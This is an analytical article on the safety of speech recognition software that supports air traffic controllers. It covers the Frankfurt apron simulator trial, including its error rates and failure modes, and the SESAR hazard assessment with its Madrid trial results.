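To limit these risks, the team aimed for high recognition rates, showed the results on the screen and let controllers correct them by hand. For overconfidence, it asked what could happen if nobody corrected an error, which is a question for the SFMECA. A favorable answer again depends on the apron having no runways and no alerts. The team used the final trial to examine the other risks and controllers' trust in the system.

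### The trial in the simulator

The final trial ran from 27 June to 1 July 2022. Each day three controllers worked at the East, Center and West positions, and three people in another room played the pilots. Fourteen controllers took part, one of them on two days. Half had already tried the software in earlier rounds.

After a training run, each team completed runs of 30 minutes under six different set-ups:

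| Runway direction | Speech support for controllers | Speech support for those playing pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No | No |
| 25 | Yes | No |
| 25 | No | Yes |
| 25 | Yes | Yes |
| 07 | No | Yes |
| 07 | Yes | Yes |

Frankfurt uses direction 25 or 07, depending mainly on the wind, and the taxi routes differ between the two. The team changed the order of the runs each day so that practice during the day would not favour one condition. Six runs a day for five days would make 30, but the article reports 29 and does not explain the difference.

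Each run contained 106 aircraft, 46 arriving and 60 departing. This was the realistic maximum for a full hour at Frankfurt in 2019, but the team fitted it into half an hour to keep the controllers constantly busy and to make up for towing and other work that the simulator left out. Landings, line-ups and take-offs ran automatically. The doubled traffic made the runs a demanding test of keeping up with data entry, but they lacked some of the interruptions of a real shift.

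The trial compared speech support with entering every instruction by mouse, which Frankfurt's controllers did not yet have to do in 2022. It therefore measured how much of this future work the software could remove, but could not show whether the software would leave controllers better off than they were at the time.

The team tested eleven hypotheses about manual inputs, workload, spare mental capacity, situational awareness, trust and speech recognition. It judged the recognition hypotheses on recordings that it had afterwards split cleanly into calls. The live results would have missed three of the four thresholds. The team had dropped another hypothesis, that speech support shortens taxi times, after earlier simulations showed no significant difference.

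None of the hypotheses concerned accidents, conflicts between aircraft or near misses, and none of the nine measured variables counted such events. The trial was also too short to reveal much about rare events, since its 29 half-hour runs covered only 14.5 hours of traffic. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the hours observed) gives an upper limit of about one dangerous event every five hours, at 95% confidence. No aviation authority would accept such a limit as evidence of safety. The results are best read as evidence of whether the software makes conditions for safe work better or worse.

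### Less clicking, lower workload

With speech support, controllers' interactions with the screen fell to about 15% of the earlier number, according to Kleinert and colleagues. Interactions fell to about 5% for orders to hold short, but only to about 21% for changes to taxi routes. Part of the overall drop came from controllers leaving some errors uncorrected, so it overstates how much work the software did correctly.

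After every run, the controllers rated their workload from 0 to 20 using the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. Its six questions cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. Some controllers had evidently misread the performance scale, so the 2023 article leaves that question out. The table shows the average of the other five, along with two measures discussed below. In each cell, the first number is without speech support and the second is with it.

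| Measure | West | Center | East | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 7.2 → 4.9 | 11.2 → 8.5 | 12.2 → 10.4 | 10.2 → 8.0 |
| Situational awareness (0 to 6, higher is better) | 4.8 → 4.9 | 3.9 → 4.4 | 3.8 → 4.4 | 4.2 → 4.6 |
| Correct colour tasks | 89.5 → 113.6 | 32.8 → 51.1 | 56.5 → 53.0 | not given |

The drop in workload from 10.2 to 8.0 is the clearest result of the trial. The 2022 paper has slightly lower averages, 9.7 and 7.5, but the same difference of 2.2 points. The team's test gave a p-value of 0.06%, which means a gap this large would arise by chance about six times in 10,000 if speech support made no difference. The article incorrectly gives this as six times in 1,000, but the error doesn't change the conclusion.

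Physical demand fell most, from 9.2 to 5.6, as expected with far fewer mouse clicks. Mental demand fell less, from 12.3 to 10.8, and the fall was not statistically significant at West or East when each was analysed separately. This matters because the safety argument depends on freeing controllers' attention for the traffic, and reducing physical effort only partly does that. The controllers knew when they had speech support, and half of them had already worked with the software during its development. Both facts could have influenced their ratings, but the large fall in manual inputs makes it unlikely that they explain the whole effect.

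### Awareness and trust

Situational awareness means knowing what the traffic is doing and what it will do next. After each run, the controllers rated six statements about it from "never" to "always", such as whether they had been ahead of the traffic or surprised by an event. The average rose from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 6. Controllers felt better able to plan their work (4.1 to 4.6) and less at risk of forgetting something important (3.9 to 4.4).

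Ratings did not improve on one item, whether controllers had started to focus on a single problem or area. The average stayed at 4.3, and at West it worsened from 4.9 to 4.2. The article gives no significance tests for these ratings, so the change at West may be due to chance. The team hypothesized only that speech support would not reduce awareness, and the averages are consistent with that.

Self-ratings can miss safety problems because a controller who hasn't noticed a false route on the screen has no reason to give a lower rating. Some researchers instead freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens, ask participants where the aircraft are and what they are about to do, and compare the answers with the actual traffic. The Frankfurt trial did not include such a test.

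The controllers rated their trust in the automation once, at the end of the day. The 15 questionnaires averaged 4.6 out of 6, with the highest score for usefulness (5.1) and the lowest for robustness in difficult situations (4.2). The six questionnaires from people playing pilots averaged 4.5. The team treated any score above the midpoint of 3 as confirming its hypothesis, and cautioned that the participants probably couldn't separate the speech software from other automation that was new to them.

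High trust helps software gain acceptance, but it is ambiguous as evidence of safety. The team listed overconfidence among the risks, and overconfident controllers would also give high trust scores. Distinguishing justified trust from overconfidence would require comparing each controller's trust score with how many of the software's errors that controller noticed.

### The colour task

The team wanted to measure workload without relying on opinion. It considered tracking the controllers' eyes, and in earlier simulations it had them sort packs of playing cards and name the missing ones. Both methods took too much effort, so for the final trial it chose the Stroop task, a classic psychological test, on a tablet. The screen shows the name of a colour printed in a different colour, such as the word "orange" in blue, and the person must press the button for the print colour. People read the word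 faster than they can name the colour, so the task requires concentration.

From the tenth to the twentieth minute of each run, the controllers did as many of these tasks as they could alongside their normal work. More correct answers suggest more spare mental capacity. With speech support, the average number of correct answers rose by more than half at Center and by about a quarter at West, but fell slightly at East.

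The two publications interpret these numbers differently. In 2022, Kleinert and colleagues called the gains at Center and West statistically significant. In 2023, *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* said that neither gain was significant by the usual limits because there were too few experiments. It also says that the number of correct tasks at East did not decrease, whereas the 2022 figures show a small decrease. The results varied widely between runs. At East without speech support, the average was 56.5 and the standard deviation was 49.5. The 2023 article counts the hypothesis as "partially validated", but "inconclusive" would be fairer.

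### What the controllers said

The team asked the controllers about safety after the runs and published a selection of typical answers. The controllers found errors easy to see and too few to create critical situations. One accepted the short delay before a command appeared, because it still appeared while the pilot was reading the instruction back. Another thought a recognition error could at worst cause a false alarm, which the trial system could not produce.

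The controllers' comments also showed that they were more willing to give a pilot an individual route, such as a shorter one, when they had speech support. When they have to enter a new taxi route by hand, they tend to accept the one the system suggests. Individual routes can save taxiing time, but the software then has to recognise more routes that differ from the standard ones.

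## Which speech errors matter most on the apron?

The Frankfurt team considered handover the most critical command. If the software transfers a flight to another controller's position by mistake, the surface movement system discards everything the correct controller then says to that flight, so one error causes several more. These mistakes appear to be rare. Missing commands were the most common failure in the final trial, while wrong callsigns and wrong taxi routes probably put the most false information on the screen.

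### About one error a minute

*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* reports the following rates for the trial. "Missing" is the rejection rate.

| | Recognised | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands, live | 88.7% | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Commands, calls split perfectly | 91.8% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Callsigns, live | 95.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
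| Callsigns, calls split perfectly | 97.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The live rates are what the controllers experienced. The other rows are based on the cleanly split recordings and show roughly what the software could achieve with the push-to-talk signal, which the team expects to be available in a real control room.

The live error rates cover 13,168 commands from only part of the trial, because verified annotations existed for about 56% of the data, according to Kleinert and colleagues. The 29 half-hour runs with three controllers each add up to about 43 hours at single positions, and 56% of that is about 24 hours. By this arithmetic, a controller gave about 540 commands an hour, of which the software got about 23 wrong and missed about 41. Dividing by all 43 hours would give only 13 wrong and 23 missed per hour, but that would include hours whose commands nobody had checked.

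A later analysis of the same recordings supports the higher figures. *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023) used 15,495 Frankfurt commands from 55 speaker sessions, or about 560 commands an hour if each session was one half-hour run.

The trial used twice the normal peak traffic, so at the same error rates a controller at a real peak might see about 12 wrong and 20 missing commands an hour. Some of these errors would be harmless, such as a missed greeting. The rates are for the speech understanding module's output before the surface movement system checks it. That check kept some wrong commands off the screen, so more commands were missing there than the table shows.

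The rates differ greatly between types of command. The next table again assumes perfectly split calls, so the live figures were probably worse.

| Command | Number given | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAXI VIA | 2,922 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| HOLD_SHORT | 1,837 | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| TAXI TO | 1,406 | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| CONTACT_FREQUENCY | 1,387 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| CONTINUE TAXI | 1,102 | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| GIVE_WAY | 728 | 10.2% | 20.3% |
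| CONTACT | 672 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| PUSHBACK | 663 | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| TURN | 359 | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| HOLD_POSITION | 223 | 0.0% | 6.6% |

These figures don't quite match the overall rates. They imply about 930 missing commands for the ten types alone, whereas the overall rate of 5.4% implies only about 720 for all types together. Neither publication on the trial explains the difference, so the table is more useful for comparing types than for counting errors.

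Misheard words cause most of the failures, but not all. When Helmke and colleagues gave the speech understanding module perfect transcripts of the Frankfurt calls, it recognised 97.1% of the commands, so about 3% failed even though every word was right. Based on the rates above, the recogniser's mistakes lowered the recognition rate by about 5 more percentage points, and badly split calls lowered it by another 3. This breakdown is approximate because the sets of recordings differ slightly.

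The software also makes more errors with some speakers than with others. In the live trial, the word error rate was 3.7% for women and 5.5% for men. The 2023 article calls a difference of this kind statistically very significant, but only four of the 14 controllers were women and the significance test treated every run as a separate observation, so a few clear speakers could explain the result. An occurrence score based on the average error rate may still be too low for a particular controller.

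### A command for the wrong aircraft

In live use, the software chose the wrong callsign about five times per hour at each position. The average call contained 2.4 commands, and a wrong callsign makes all of them wrong. If the calls with wrong callsigns contained the average number of commands, they would account for about half of all wrong commands.

Similar callsigns are an obvious cause of errors. Helmke and colleagues describe a call to "lufthansa four four six" that the recogniser transcribed as "lufthansa four five six". There was no such flight, but DLH446 and DLH457 were both present, and each differed from the recognised words by one digit. The software had assigned a call five seconds earlier to DLH457, so it chose DLH457 again. The developers had added this check of the previous call to interpret pilots' abbreviated readbacks. Without recordings of the pilots, the check linked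 one controller call to another, which Helmke and colleagues attribute to a probable programming error.

If the call contained a taxi route, the controller may hold other traffic for a movement by DLH457 that never happens. More seriously, the controller may approve a pushback into the path of DLH446, because its real route is not on the screen. The controller, the pilots or the tug driver still have a chance to notice the conflict before the aircraft meet, and taxiing aircraft move slowly.

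Callsign prediction prevents most of these errors, far more than any other safeguard in the published results. On perfectly split calls, the software recognised 81.1% of callsigns without the list of expected flights and 97.4% with it. Wrong callsigns fell from 9.6% to 1.3%. For whole commands, wrong ones fell from 10.5% to 3.2% and missing ones from 13.7% to 5.4%.

The list works because it is short, averaging nine callsigns in the Frankfurt data. But a short list can leave out the right flight, which happened for 2.3% of the callsigns that controllers addressed. The software may then choose the closest callsign on the list, which belongs to another aircraft.

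The surface movement system later catches some wrong callsigns by checking who is responsible for the flight and whether the command fits the traffic. Neither check is likely to help if the intended flight and the one recognized by mistake are both departures under the same controller. Such pairs with similar callsigns must be common at an airline's main hub.

### Wrong routes and stops

Taxi routes are the most common commands in the table and, at the error rates it lists, account for the largest number of wrong commands. A route may contain several taxiways, and one wrong taxiway makes the whole command count as wrong. The screen then highlights the right aircraft and shows a route to a believable destination, with an error in only one section. Such an error is probably harder to notice than a route assigned to the wrong aircraft.

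A missing TAXI VIA can also produce a false route. When the system receives a new destination, it calculates a route and then adapts it to any taxiways the controller has named. If the software recognises "taxi to A58" but misses "via L and N8", the screen shows the calculated route without that adaptation. In the published rates, this counts as a missing command, although the controller sees a complete and possibly wrong route. The risk is greatest when the controller assigns a route other than the usual one, which controllers in the trial did more readily with speech support.

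For stop points, wrong entries are rarer than missed commands but more dangerous. The software missed 9.9% of HOLD_SHORT commands and got 0.8% wrong. If it misses one, the screen shows the aircraft as free to pass a junction, while the pilot, who heard the instruction, stops there. Traffic may slow down because the controller expects the aircraft to keep moving. If the software enters a stop that the pilot never received, the controller may send another aircraft across that junction, believing the first one will wait.

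### Giving way to the wrong aircraft

GIVE_WAY has by far the highest error rates, with 10.2% wrong and 20.3% missing. Controllers phrase it in many different ways, and the developers had not written rules for all of them.

These rates measure only whether the software recognised the command. A command counts as correctly recognised if the software extracts "give way to the A320 from the right". The surface movement system must then work out which A320 the controller meant, and neither publication reports how often it succeeded. The share of give-way symbols pointing to the wrong aircraft could therefore have been higher than 10.2% if the system misidentified aircraft, or lower if it discarded some implausible commands.

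In the example of Lufthansa 422, the system holds back the instruction to continue until the Air France A321 has passed. If two Air France A321s are approaching, the system may pick the wrong one. If it picks the first when the pilot has to wait for the second, it will show Lufthansa 422 as free to continue while the aircraft is still standing. If it picks the second when the pilot has to wait only for the first, it will show Lufthansa 422 as waiting after the aircraft has moved off. The second error is worse because the controller may give another aircraft the space that Lufthansa 422 is entering.

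### Commands that never arrive

A command can go missing because the recogniser misheard it, no rule covers its wording, or a check removed it. The software could not correctly enter "hold abeam" and "pushback abeam", which refer to a point level with something else, even when the controller spoke clearly, because the project ran out of resources to implement them.

The system displays a notice if it finds no commands in a call. If it extracts only three of four commands, however, it displays no notice, and the controller has to spot the missing one without a false entry on the screen to attract attention.

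The immediate effect is mild because the pilot still carries out the instruction, and controllers in the trial left some gaps unfilled. The danger grows as more aircraft on the screen have outdated routes or lack stop points, and the display becomes less useful for planning. A colleague who takes over the position would also inherit the gaps.

People may be particularly likely to overlook missing entries. In *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), people playing pilots in an en-route simulation often failed to enter an altitude when the software had not supplied one. They were not controllers, and many had only a few hours of training, so this is only weak evidence about how controllers would perform on the apron.

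### Late output and calls cut in two

The software can finish processing a call only after it detects that the controller has stopped talking. If detection is late, the commands appear late. Neither publication on the trial gives the delay in seconds, but the controllers accepted it.

A longer delay would leave the controller planning with outdated information for a few seconds. The controller might also assume that the software had failed and start entering the route by hand. The software's version could then arrive and replace the manual entry, so even a correct command could become unwanted.

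If the software decides too early that a call has ended, it cuts the call in two. For example, a pause after "taxi" in "lufthansa one alfa taxi november november eight" leaves the route in a second piece with no callsign. The software joins two pieces less than 2.5 seconds apart unless they contain different callsigns.

Helmke and colleagues tested this repair on 8,849 Frankfurt calls. The software had split 259 of them (2.9%), and the repair rejoined 219 of those (84.6%). It never joined two separate calls. Most of the 40 splits it missed were inside a callsign, perhaps because each fragment resembled a different flight's callsign, so the rule against joining two callsigns applied. A split there could lead to a wrong callsign as well as missing commands.

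On the first day of the trial, before the team switched on the repair, the callsign recognition rate was 95.4% live, compared with 98.6% for perfectly split calls. On the other days, the gap was about half as large, 95.1% against 96.7%.

### One mistaken handover

Apron controllers hand flights over to one another as aircraft move between areas. With speech support, the software carried out almost all of these handovers, and the number done manually fell to about 6% of its earlier level.

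After a mistaken handover, the same check blocks correct commands. Suppose the software transfers Lufthansa 422 from Center to West while the pilot is still talking to Center. The Center controller gives the flight a new route and later tells it to hold short of a taxiway. The pilot follows both instructions, but the system discards them because it has assigned the flight to West. The screen keeps showing the old route. With every further call, the system's record differs more from what the aircraft is doing, even if the software recognises every word.

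Recognition may also get worse, because callsign prediction relies on the responsible position too. Lufthansa 422 could disappear from Center's list, and the software might then mistake it for a similar callsign still on the list and make false entries for that aircraft. The publications do not report such a case, but it follows from the way the two functions share data.

The developers made the transfer easy to notice and reverse. A manual handover barely changes the display, so they added a visible signal for automatic ones. An undo button returns the flight to its previous position with one click. If the controller clicks it at once, the next command goes through normally. If the controller notices the transfer only after two more calls, the button prevents further losses, but the controller presumably has to enter the discarded commands by hand.

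The published table has no row for handovers, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. The closest commands are CONTACT and CONTACT_FREQUENCY, which tell the pilot whom to call next and probably trigger the transfer. Their error rates imply about a dozen wrong commands, or roughly one every two hours at a position in doubled traffic. In some of these, only the frequency may have been wrong.

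A missed handover could cause similar problems and was probably more frequent, as the software missed 3.6% of CONTACT_FREQUENCY commands. The flight would stay assigned to the first position, and the system would discard what the next controller said to it. The undo button would not help because there would be no action to reverse, so someone would have to notice the error and transfer the flight by hand.

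### How a check turns a wrong command into a missing one

Most of the software's checks discard commands. Suppose a controller sends a flight to stand V158, and the software extracts both TAXI TO V158 and TAXI TO V106. The rule against two destinations in one call deletes both. The controller no longer risks planning around the false destination, but has to enter the correct one by hand.

Checks can work better if they run while the software is still interpreting a call, because a check at the end can normally only delete commands. Helmke and colleagues describe a call that seems to contain a change of radio frequency, although the number isn't among the frequencies in use. An early check lets the software try to read those words as part of another command. In their tests, early checks of this kind lowered the share of wrong commands and raised the share of correct ones.

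Confidence thresholds also delete commands. The software gives each command a plausibility value between 0 and 1 and discards those below a set limit. A high limit removes more wrong commands and more correct ones. To choose a limit, Helmke and colleagues used the F-score, which combines precision and recall. Precision falls when the software extracts wrong commands, and recall falls when it misses commands:

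$$F_\alpha = \frac{(1+\alpha^2)\cdot \text{precision}\cdot \text{recall}}{\alpha^2\cdot \text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With α = 1, precision and recall count equally. The study used α = 0.5, which gives more weight to precision, because the participating controllers mostly wanted few wrong commands. For whole commands, limits between 0.4 and 0.6 worked well. For callsigns, the best range was generally 0.7 to 0.8, and for Frankfurt it was as high as 0.95.

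The table shows why the weighting matters. The first row applies the live rates to 1,000 commands. The second is a hypothetical case in which a threshold removes 20 wrong and 10 correct commands, and each of the 20 wrong commands had replaced one that the controller actually gave.

| | Correct | Wrong | Missing | F-score, α = 1 | F-score, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 887 | 43 | 75 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
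| With threshold | 877 | 23 | 105 | 0.932 | 0.957 |

The threshold makes the software slightly worse if precision and recall have equal weight, but better if precision has more. The right weighting depends on whether a wrong entry does more harm than a missing one. A wrong stop point probably does more harm than a missing one, but a missing route that nobody notices may be worse than a wrong one that the controller corrects immediately.

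Conversely, recognising more commands can produce more errors. In the 2024 en-route simulation, Helmke and colleagues extended the software to recognise more waypoints, the named points towards which controllers direct aircraft. Between the first and last trials, the recognition rate for these commands rose from 18.0% to 40.9%, but the error rate also rose, from 8.2% to 19.3%.

### Three rows of a worksheet

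The worksheet below scores three of these failures for an apron without automatic alerts. All the scores are invented for illustration.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong callsign | Two similar callsigns under one controller | False route for one aircraft, no new route for another | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
| Wrong taxi route | One misheard taxiway | Right aircraft, partly false route | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
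| Dropped command | Wording that no rule covers | Old or incomplete entry remains | 2 | 8 | 5 | 80 |

A wrong callsign has the highest severity because it makes the records of two aircraft wrong. Its detection score is low because the wrong aircraft lights up. The earlier example of a misassigned route gave this failure an occurrence score of 3, but the trial had about five wrong callsigns per hour at each position, so a higher score such as 6 is easier to defend.

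The wrong route has the highest RPN and the wrong callsign the lowest. But if an expert pointed out that controllers often turn to the next aircraft before the highlight appears, the team might raise the detection score for the wrong callsign from 3 to 4. Its RPN would then rise to 96, the highest of the three. A similar one-point change for the dropped command would also give 96. The ranking therefore depends on differences too small for experts to judge reliably.

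A mistaken handover would rank even lower by RPN. Because it is rare and clearly visible, it would score 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, giving an RPN of only 80 even at the maximum severity of 10. That is below the wrong taxi route, although the team considered handover the most critical command. The RPN has no separate score for how many further errors a failure causes or how quickly someone can reverse it. A team can account for the undo button only by lowering the severity score, which assumes that the controller will use the button in time.

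## What did the European assessment for approach and en-route control find?

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues identified eight hazards that speech software could create for approach and en-route controllers, and concluded that none has an immediate effect on safety. They did this work for PJ.10-W2-96, a SESAR project that tested speech software in four trials. The Danish consultancy Integra led the safety assessment, with participation from DLR and the Spanish research centre CRIDA.

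At Frankfurt, experts went through the software's functions and scored the ways each could fail. The SESAR team instead began with the controller's work, described how a software failure would disturb it, and then looked for causes. SESAR's method also covers how much a new tool reduces existing risks when it works, but the article deals only with the risk the tool adds when it fails.

### From use cases to severity classes

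With help from experts in the field, the team selected four uses of the software: highlighting an aircraft when its pilot calls, highlighting it when the controller calls it, listing the controller's commands in a window for reference, and filling in radar labels.

For each use, the team drew a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which pilot, controller and computer systems exchange information. The team and the experts went through these diagrams and marked every point where a failure could lead to an unsafe situation. They identified the eight hazards this way.

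A workshop of three controllers, the designers of the concept and safety experts then described the effect of each hazard and gave it a severity class. The class determines how often the hazard may occur:

| Severity class | Effect | Highest tolerable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | Serious incident | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | Major incident | 1 in 100,000 |
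| 4 | Significant incident | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | No immediate effect on safety | No limit |

Finally, the team used fault trees to find the causes of each hazard and derive requirements for the software. A short bottom-up analysis of the software's components supplemented the fault trees.

### The eight hazards

| | Hazard | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output appears late | The controller concentrates on one flight until the display is right |
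| 2 | No highlight after a pilot's call | The controller searches the screen, as today |
| 3 | No highlight after a controller's call | Negligible, because the controller is already looking at the aircraft |
| 4 | Wrong aircraft highlighted after a pilot's call | The controller may give an instruction to the wrong flight |
| 5 | Wrong aircraft highlighted after a controller's call | Negligible, for the same reason as hazard 3 |
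| 6 | Command missing | The controller enters it by hand |
| 7 | Command wrong, or never given | The controller has to notice and correct it |
| 8 | Command entered for the wrong aircraft | One label is false, while the right pilot follows the spoken instruction |

The workshop put all eight in class 5. This is easy to accept for most of them. If a highlight or command is missing, the controller works as they do today, with some extra workload. A wrong command can take more effort than a missing one, because in some systems the controller also has to correct the route in the flight plan.

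The workshop rated hazard 8 expecting that clearance monitoring aids would soon detect the error if the controller missed it. These programs compare an aircraft's actual path with the instructions in its label. A control centre without them would have to rate the hazard again.

### A wrong highlight after a pilot's call

Hazard 4 is the hardest to reconcile with a class 5 rating. Suppose DLH446 and DLH457 are in the same sector. The crew of DLH446 asks to descend, but the software highlights DLH457. The controller sees free airspace below DLH457 and clears it to descend.

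Here the software's error leads the controller to speak a wrong instruction, which the pilot then follows. When the error is a wrong radar label, the pilot still hears the right instruction.

The workshop recognized that the highlight could make the controller more confident of having the right flight. It still chose class 5 because the readback or the planning controller, a colleague who coordinates the sector's traffic, might clear up the confusion. It also considered the situation not significantly different from today's, in which a controller sometimes enters a clearance in the wrong label.

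The readback is a weak safeguard against this error, because the crew of DLH457 would repeat the clearance correctly, with their own callsign. The pilots would catch the error only if the DLH457 crew questioned a descent they had not requested, or if the DLH446 crew noticed that another flight had received their answer. Clearance monitoring would not help, because DLH457 would be flying as instructed. A planning controller might notice, but at night many centres have one person doing both jobs.

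The comparison with today also understates the hazard. A clearance given to the wrong aircraft changes that aircraft's path, whereas one entered in the wrong label makes a record false. Confusion between similar callsigns is a closer comparison. It already happens without speech software, but that doesn't make it less serious. An aircraft that descends unexpectedly towards another could justify class 4 or a more serious class.

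Correct highlights may prevent some of these mix-ups. In a trial in Rome, all six controllers agreed that highlighting an aircraft when they spoke its callsign could help them avoid confusing similar flights, according to the project's validation report, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.100-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR-TRL6 TVALR* (2023). The software might therefore reduce callsign confusion overall, but none of the four trials measured this.

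### Why the verdict carries the argument

The class 5 rating removes any limit on how often the hazards may occur. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. The team's requirements allow the software to get up to 2.5% of controllers' commands wrong. If a flight receives ten commands per hour, which is an assumption and not a figure from the study, the result is:

$$10 \times 0.025 = 0.25 \text{ wrong commands per flight hour}$$

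That is one wrong command every four flight hours, or 250 times the limit for class 4. To meet the class 4 limit through accuracy alone, the software could get at most one command in 10,000 wrong. The 2.5% limit is therefore acceptable only if wrong commands belong in class 5.

Ten commands per hour is a cautious assumption for approach control. The traffic figures for the project's Vienna trial imply that each arrival received about 13 radar label commands within a 35-minute run.

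The software could still be acceptable with a class 4 rating if the team defined the hazard as a wrong command that nobody corrects, because only uncorrected errors would then count towards the limit. But the team would have to prove that controllers and other safeguards catch all but one in 250 wrong commands, which it does not have to do with class 5.

The same problem arises with hazard 4. If each flight calls once per hour and the software highlights the wrong aircraft for 1% of these calls, the hazard occurs 0.01 times per flight hour, ten times the class 4 limit. Few of these highlights would mislead the controller, but the assessment contains no estimate of how many. The safety argument therefore relies heavily on judgements made in one workshop with three controllers.

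### Requirements based on operational needs

Because no hazard had a frequency limit, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues derived the requirements from what controllers need to do their work without disruption. The main ones are:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Controllers' commands | More than 85% recognized, less than 2.5% wrong |
| Pilots' commands | More than 75% recognized, less than 5% wrong |
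| Callsigns | Output within one second of the end of the call; no highlight if confidence is low |
| Other output | Within two seconds of the end of the call, for 99.9% of controllers' calls |
| Types of command | No significant differences in recognition between frequently used types |
| Controls | Manual correction, a button to reject commands, and a way to switch the software off and on |

These figures describe software that controllers would find useful, but they don't show that software meeting them is safe. The reject button helps only after the controller has noticed an error, and the off switch addresses repeated failures but not the first one.

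The list has no numerical limit for wrong callsigns, although hazards 4, 5 and 8 all concern them. A command with the wrong callsign counts as wrong, so the limits on commands indirectly limit some callsign errors. But a pilot's first call on entering a sector may contain no command to count. The limit for pilots is also twice the limit for controllers, even though hazard 4 starts with a pilot's call.

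The assessment's conclusion that the trials met the requirements and the software outperformed expectations is too favourable. In the Vienna trial, 2.4% of the commands shown in the radar labels were wrong, just inside the limit, but the figure for all commands was 2.8%. SESAR Joint Undertaking also reports that the software failed the criterion for similar performance across command types, which allowed a difference of at most 2.5%.

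The project's maturity review later judged that criterion too strict. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.120-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR TRL6 Contextual Note* (2023) explains that getting a number wrong is likely to be more critical than failing to recognize an instruction to fly directly to a waypoint. This is a sensible reason to relax the criterion, but it exposes a weakness in the hazard list, where Hazard 7 gives every wrong command, from an altitude to a radio frequency, the same severity class. Rating each type of command separately might have produced different results.

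### The Madrid trial

The Madrid trial tested highlighting and the window that lists commands. When the software recognized a callsign, a white circle flashed around the aircraft for five seconds. The Spanish air navigation provider ENAIRE, the technology company Indra and CRIDA ran the trial in November 2021 with two controllers. It simulated two en-route sectors at night, when one controller often does the work of two.

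The developers wanted almost no wrong highlights and accepted that the software would miss many callsigns. The software highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognized the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. The team also ran the software on recordings of real calls from several Spanish en-route sectors.

| Callsigns found | Simulation | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken by controllers | 84% | 87% |
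| Spoken by pilots | 67% | 49% |

The software never identified a wrong callsign, but in the real recordings it missed half of the pilots' callsigns, which are the ones a controller most needs help with. The people playing pilots in the simulation all had Spanish accents and spoke over a clear connection. The real recordings were noisier and included crews from 29 airlines in 18 countries.

Finding no errors is a good result, but the sample was too small to show that such errors are extremely rare. The two sets contained 845 pilots' callsigns if, as the percentage implies, the article's table swapped the total and the number found for the simulation. With no errors in 845 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At one call per flight hour, that rate would be about four times the class 4 limit.

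The missed callsigns also made the list of commands less useful. In the simulation, the software identified the type of command correctly in 89% of cases. It got the type, value and other details all right in 72% of cases, and all of these plus the callsign in 60%, far below the required 85%.

When the callsign came at the end of the call, the result appeared after 0.9 seconds, which the controllers found adequate. But it took up to 3.0 seconds when the callsign came at the beginning, and they did not find that adequate.

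With the software, the controllers' average workload rating fell from 9.1 to 7.9 out of 20, and their average rating for situational awareness rose from 4.0 to 4.4. Only two controllers took part, so these changes are weak evidence that the software helped. SESAR Joint Undertaking has low confidence in the trial's quantitative results, apart from the recognition and error rates. The controllers considered recognition too poor for real operations.

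### Missing output or wrong output

The Madrid controllers said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight if the software found more callsigns. Their preference is useful evidence about usability but weak evidence about safety, because they had not experienced such an error with the software, which never highlighted a wrong aircraft during the trial.

Other software finds many more callsigns. *Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition* reports a recognition rate of 93.8% for controllers and pilots in recordings from the London approach area. Without surveillance data to narrow the choice, the rate was 82.7%. On calls from Iceland's controllers, the software got 2.8% of callsigns wrong even with surveillance data. Accepting that error rate would mean 28 wrong highlights in every 1,000 calls. The recordings differ too much for a direct comparison with Madrid.

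When a pilot calls, a missing highlight is clearly safer than a wrong one. Without a highlight, the controller has to find the aircraft unaided, as controllers do now, but a wrong highlight draws the controller's attention to another flight. The difference is smaller when the controller calls, because the controller has already chosen the aircraft. A developer could therefore set a stricter confidence threshold for pilots' calls than for controllers' calls.

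Better recognition may also make each remaining error more dangerous. Controllers have to keep searching the screen themselves if the software highlights only half of the callers, but if it is right 98 times out of 100, they may stop searching and follow the highlight even when it is wrong. The number of wrong highlights alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk.

As a compromise, the workshop suggested highlighting uncertain results in a different colour, which would give the controller a hint without presenting it as reliable. The requirements in the article don't include this idea and specify no highlight when confidence is low.

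The project's final classification reflects the weaker results for highlighting. SESAR rates technology readiness on a nine-level scale, where level 6 means a successful demonstration in a relevant environment. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, recognition of controllers' commands reached level 6, but highlighting had not done so by June 2023. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues nevertheless describe speech recognition in general as ready for industrialization.

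### How far the verdict reaches

DLR's *Safe use of automatic radiotelephony understanding in air traffic control* (November 2023) summarized the assessment as showing that no additional safety risks are to be expected at the controller's workplace. The article itself covers only particular uses in approach and en-route sectors of medium complexity, and it warns that the results may not apply to other environments. Each control centre would still have to do its own investigation before using the software.

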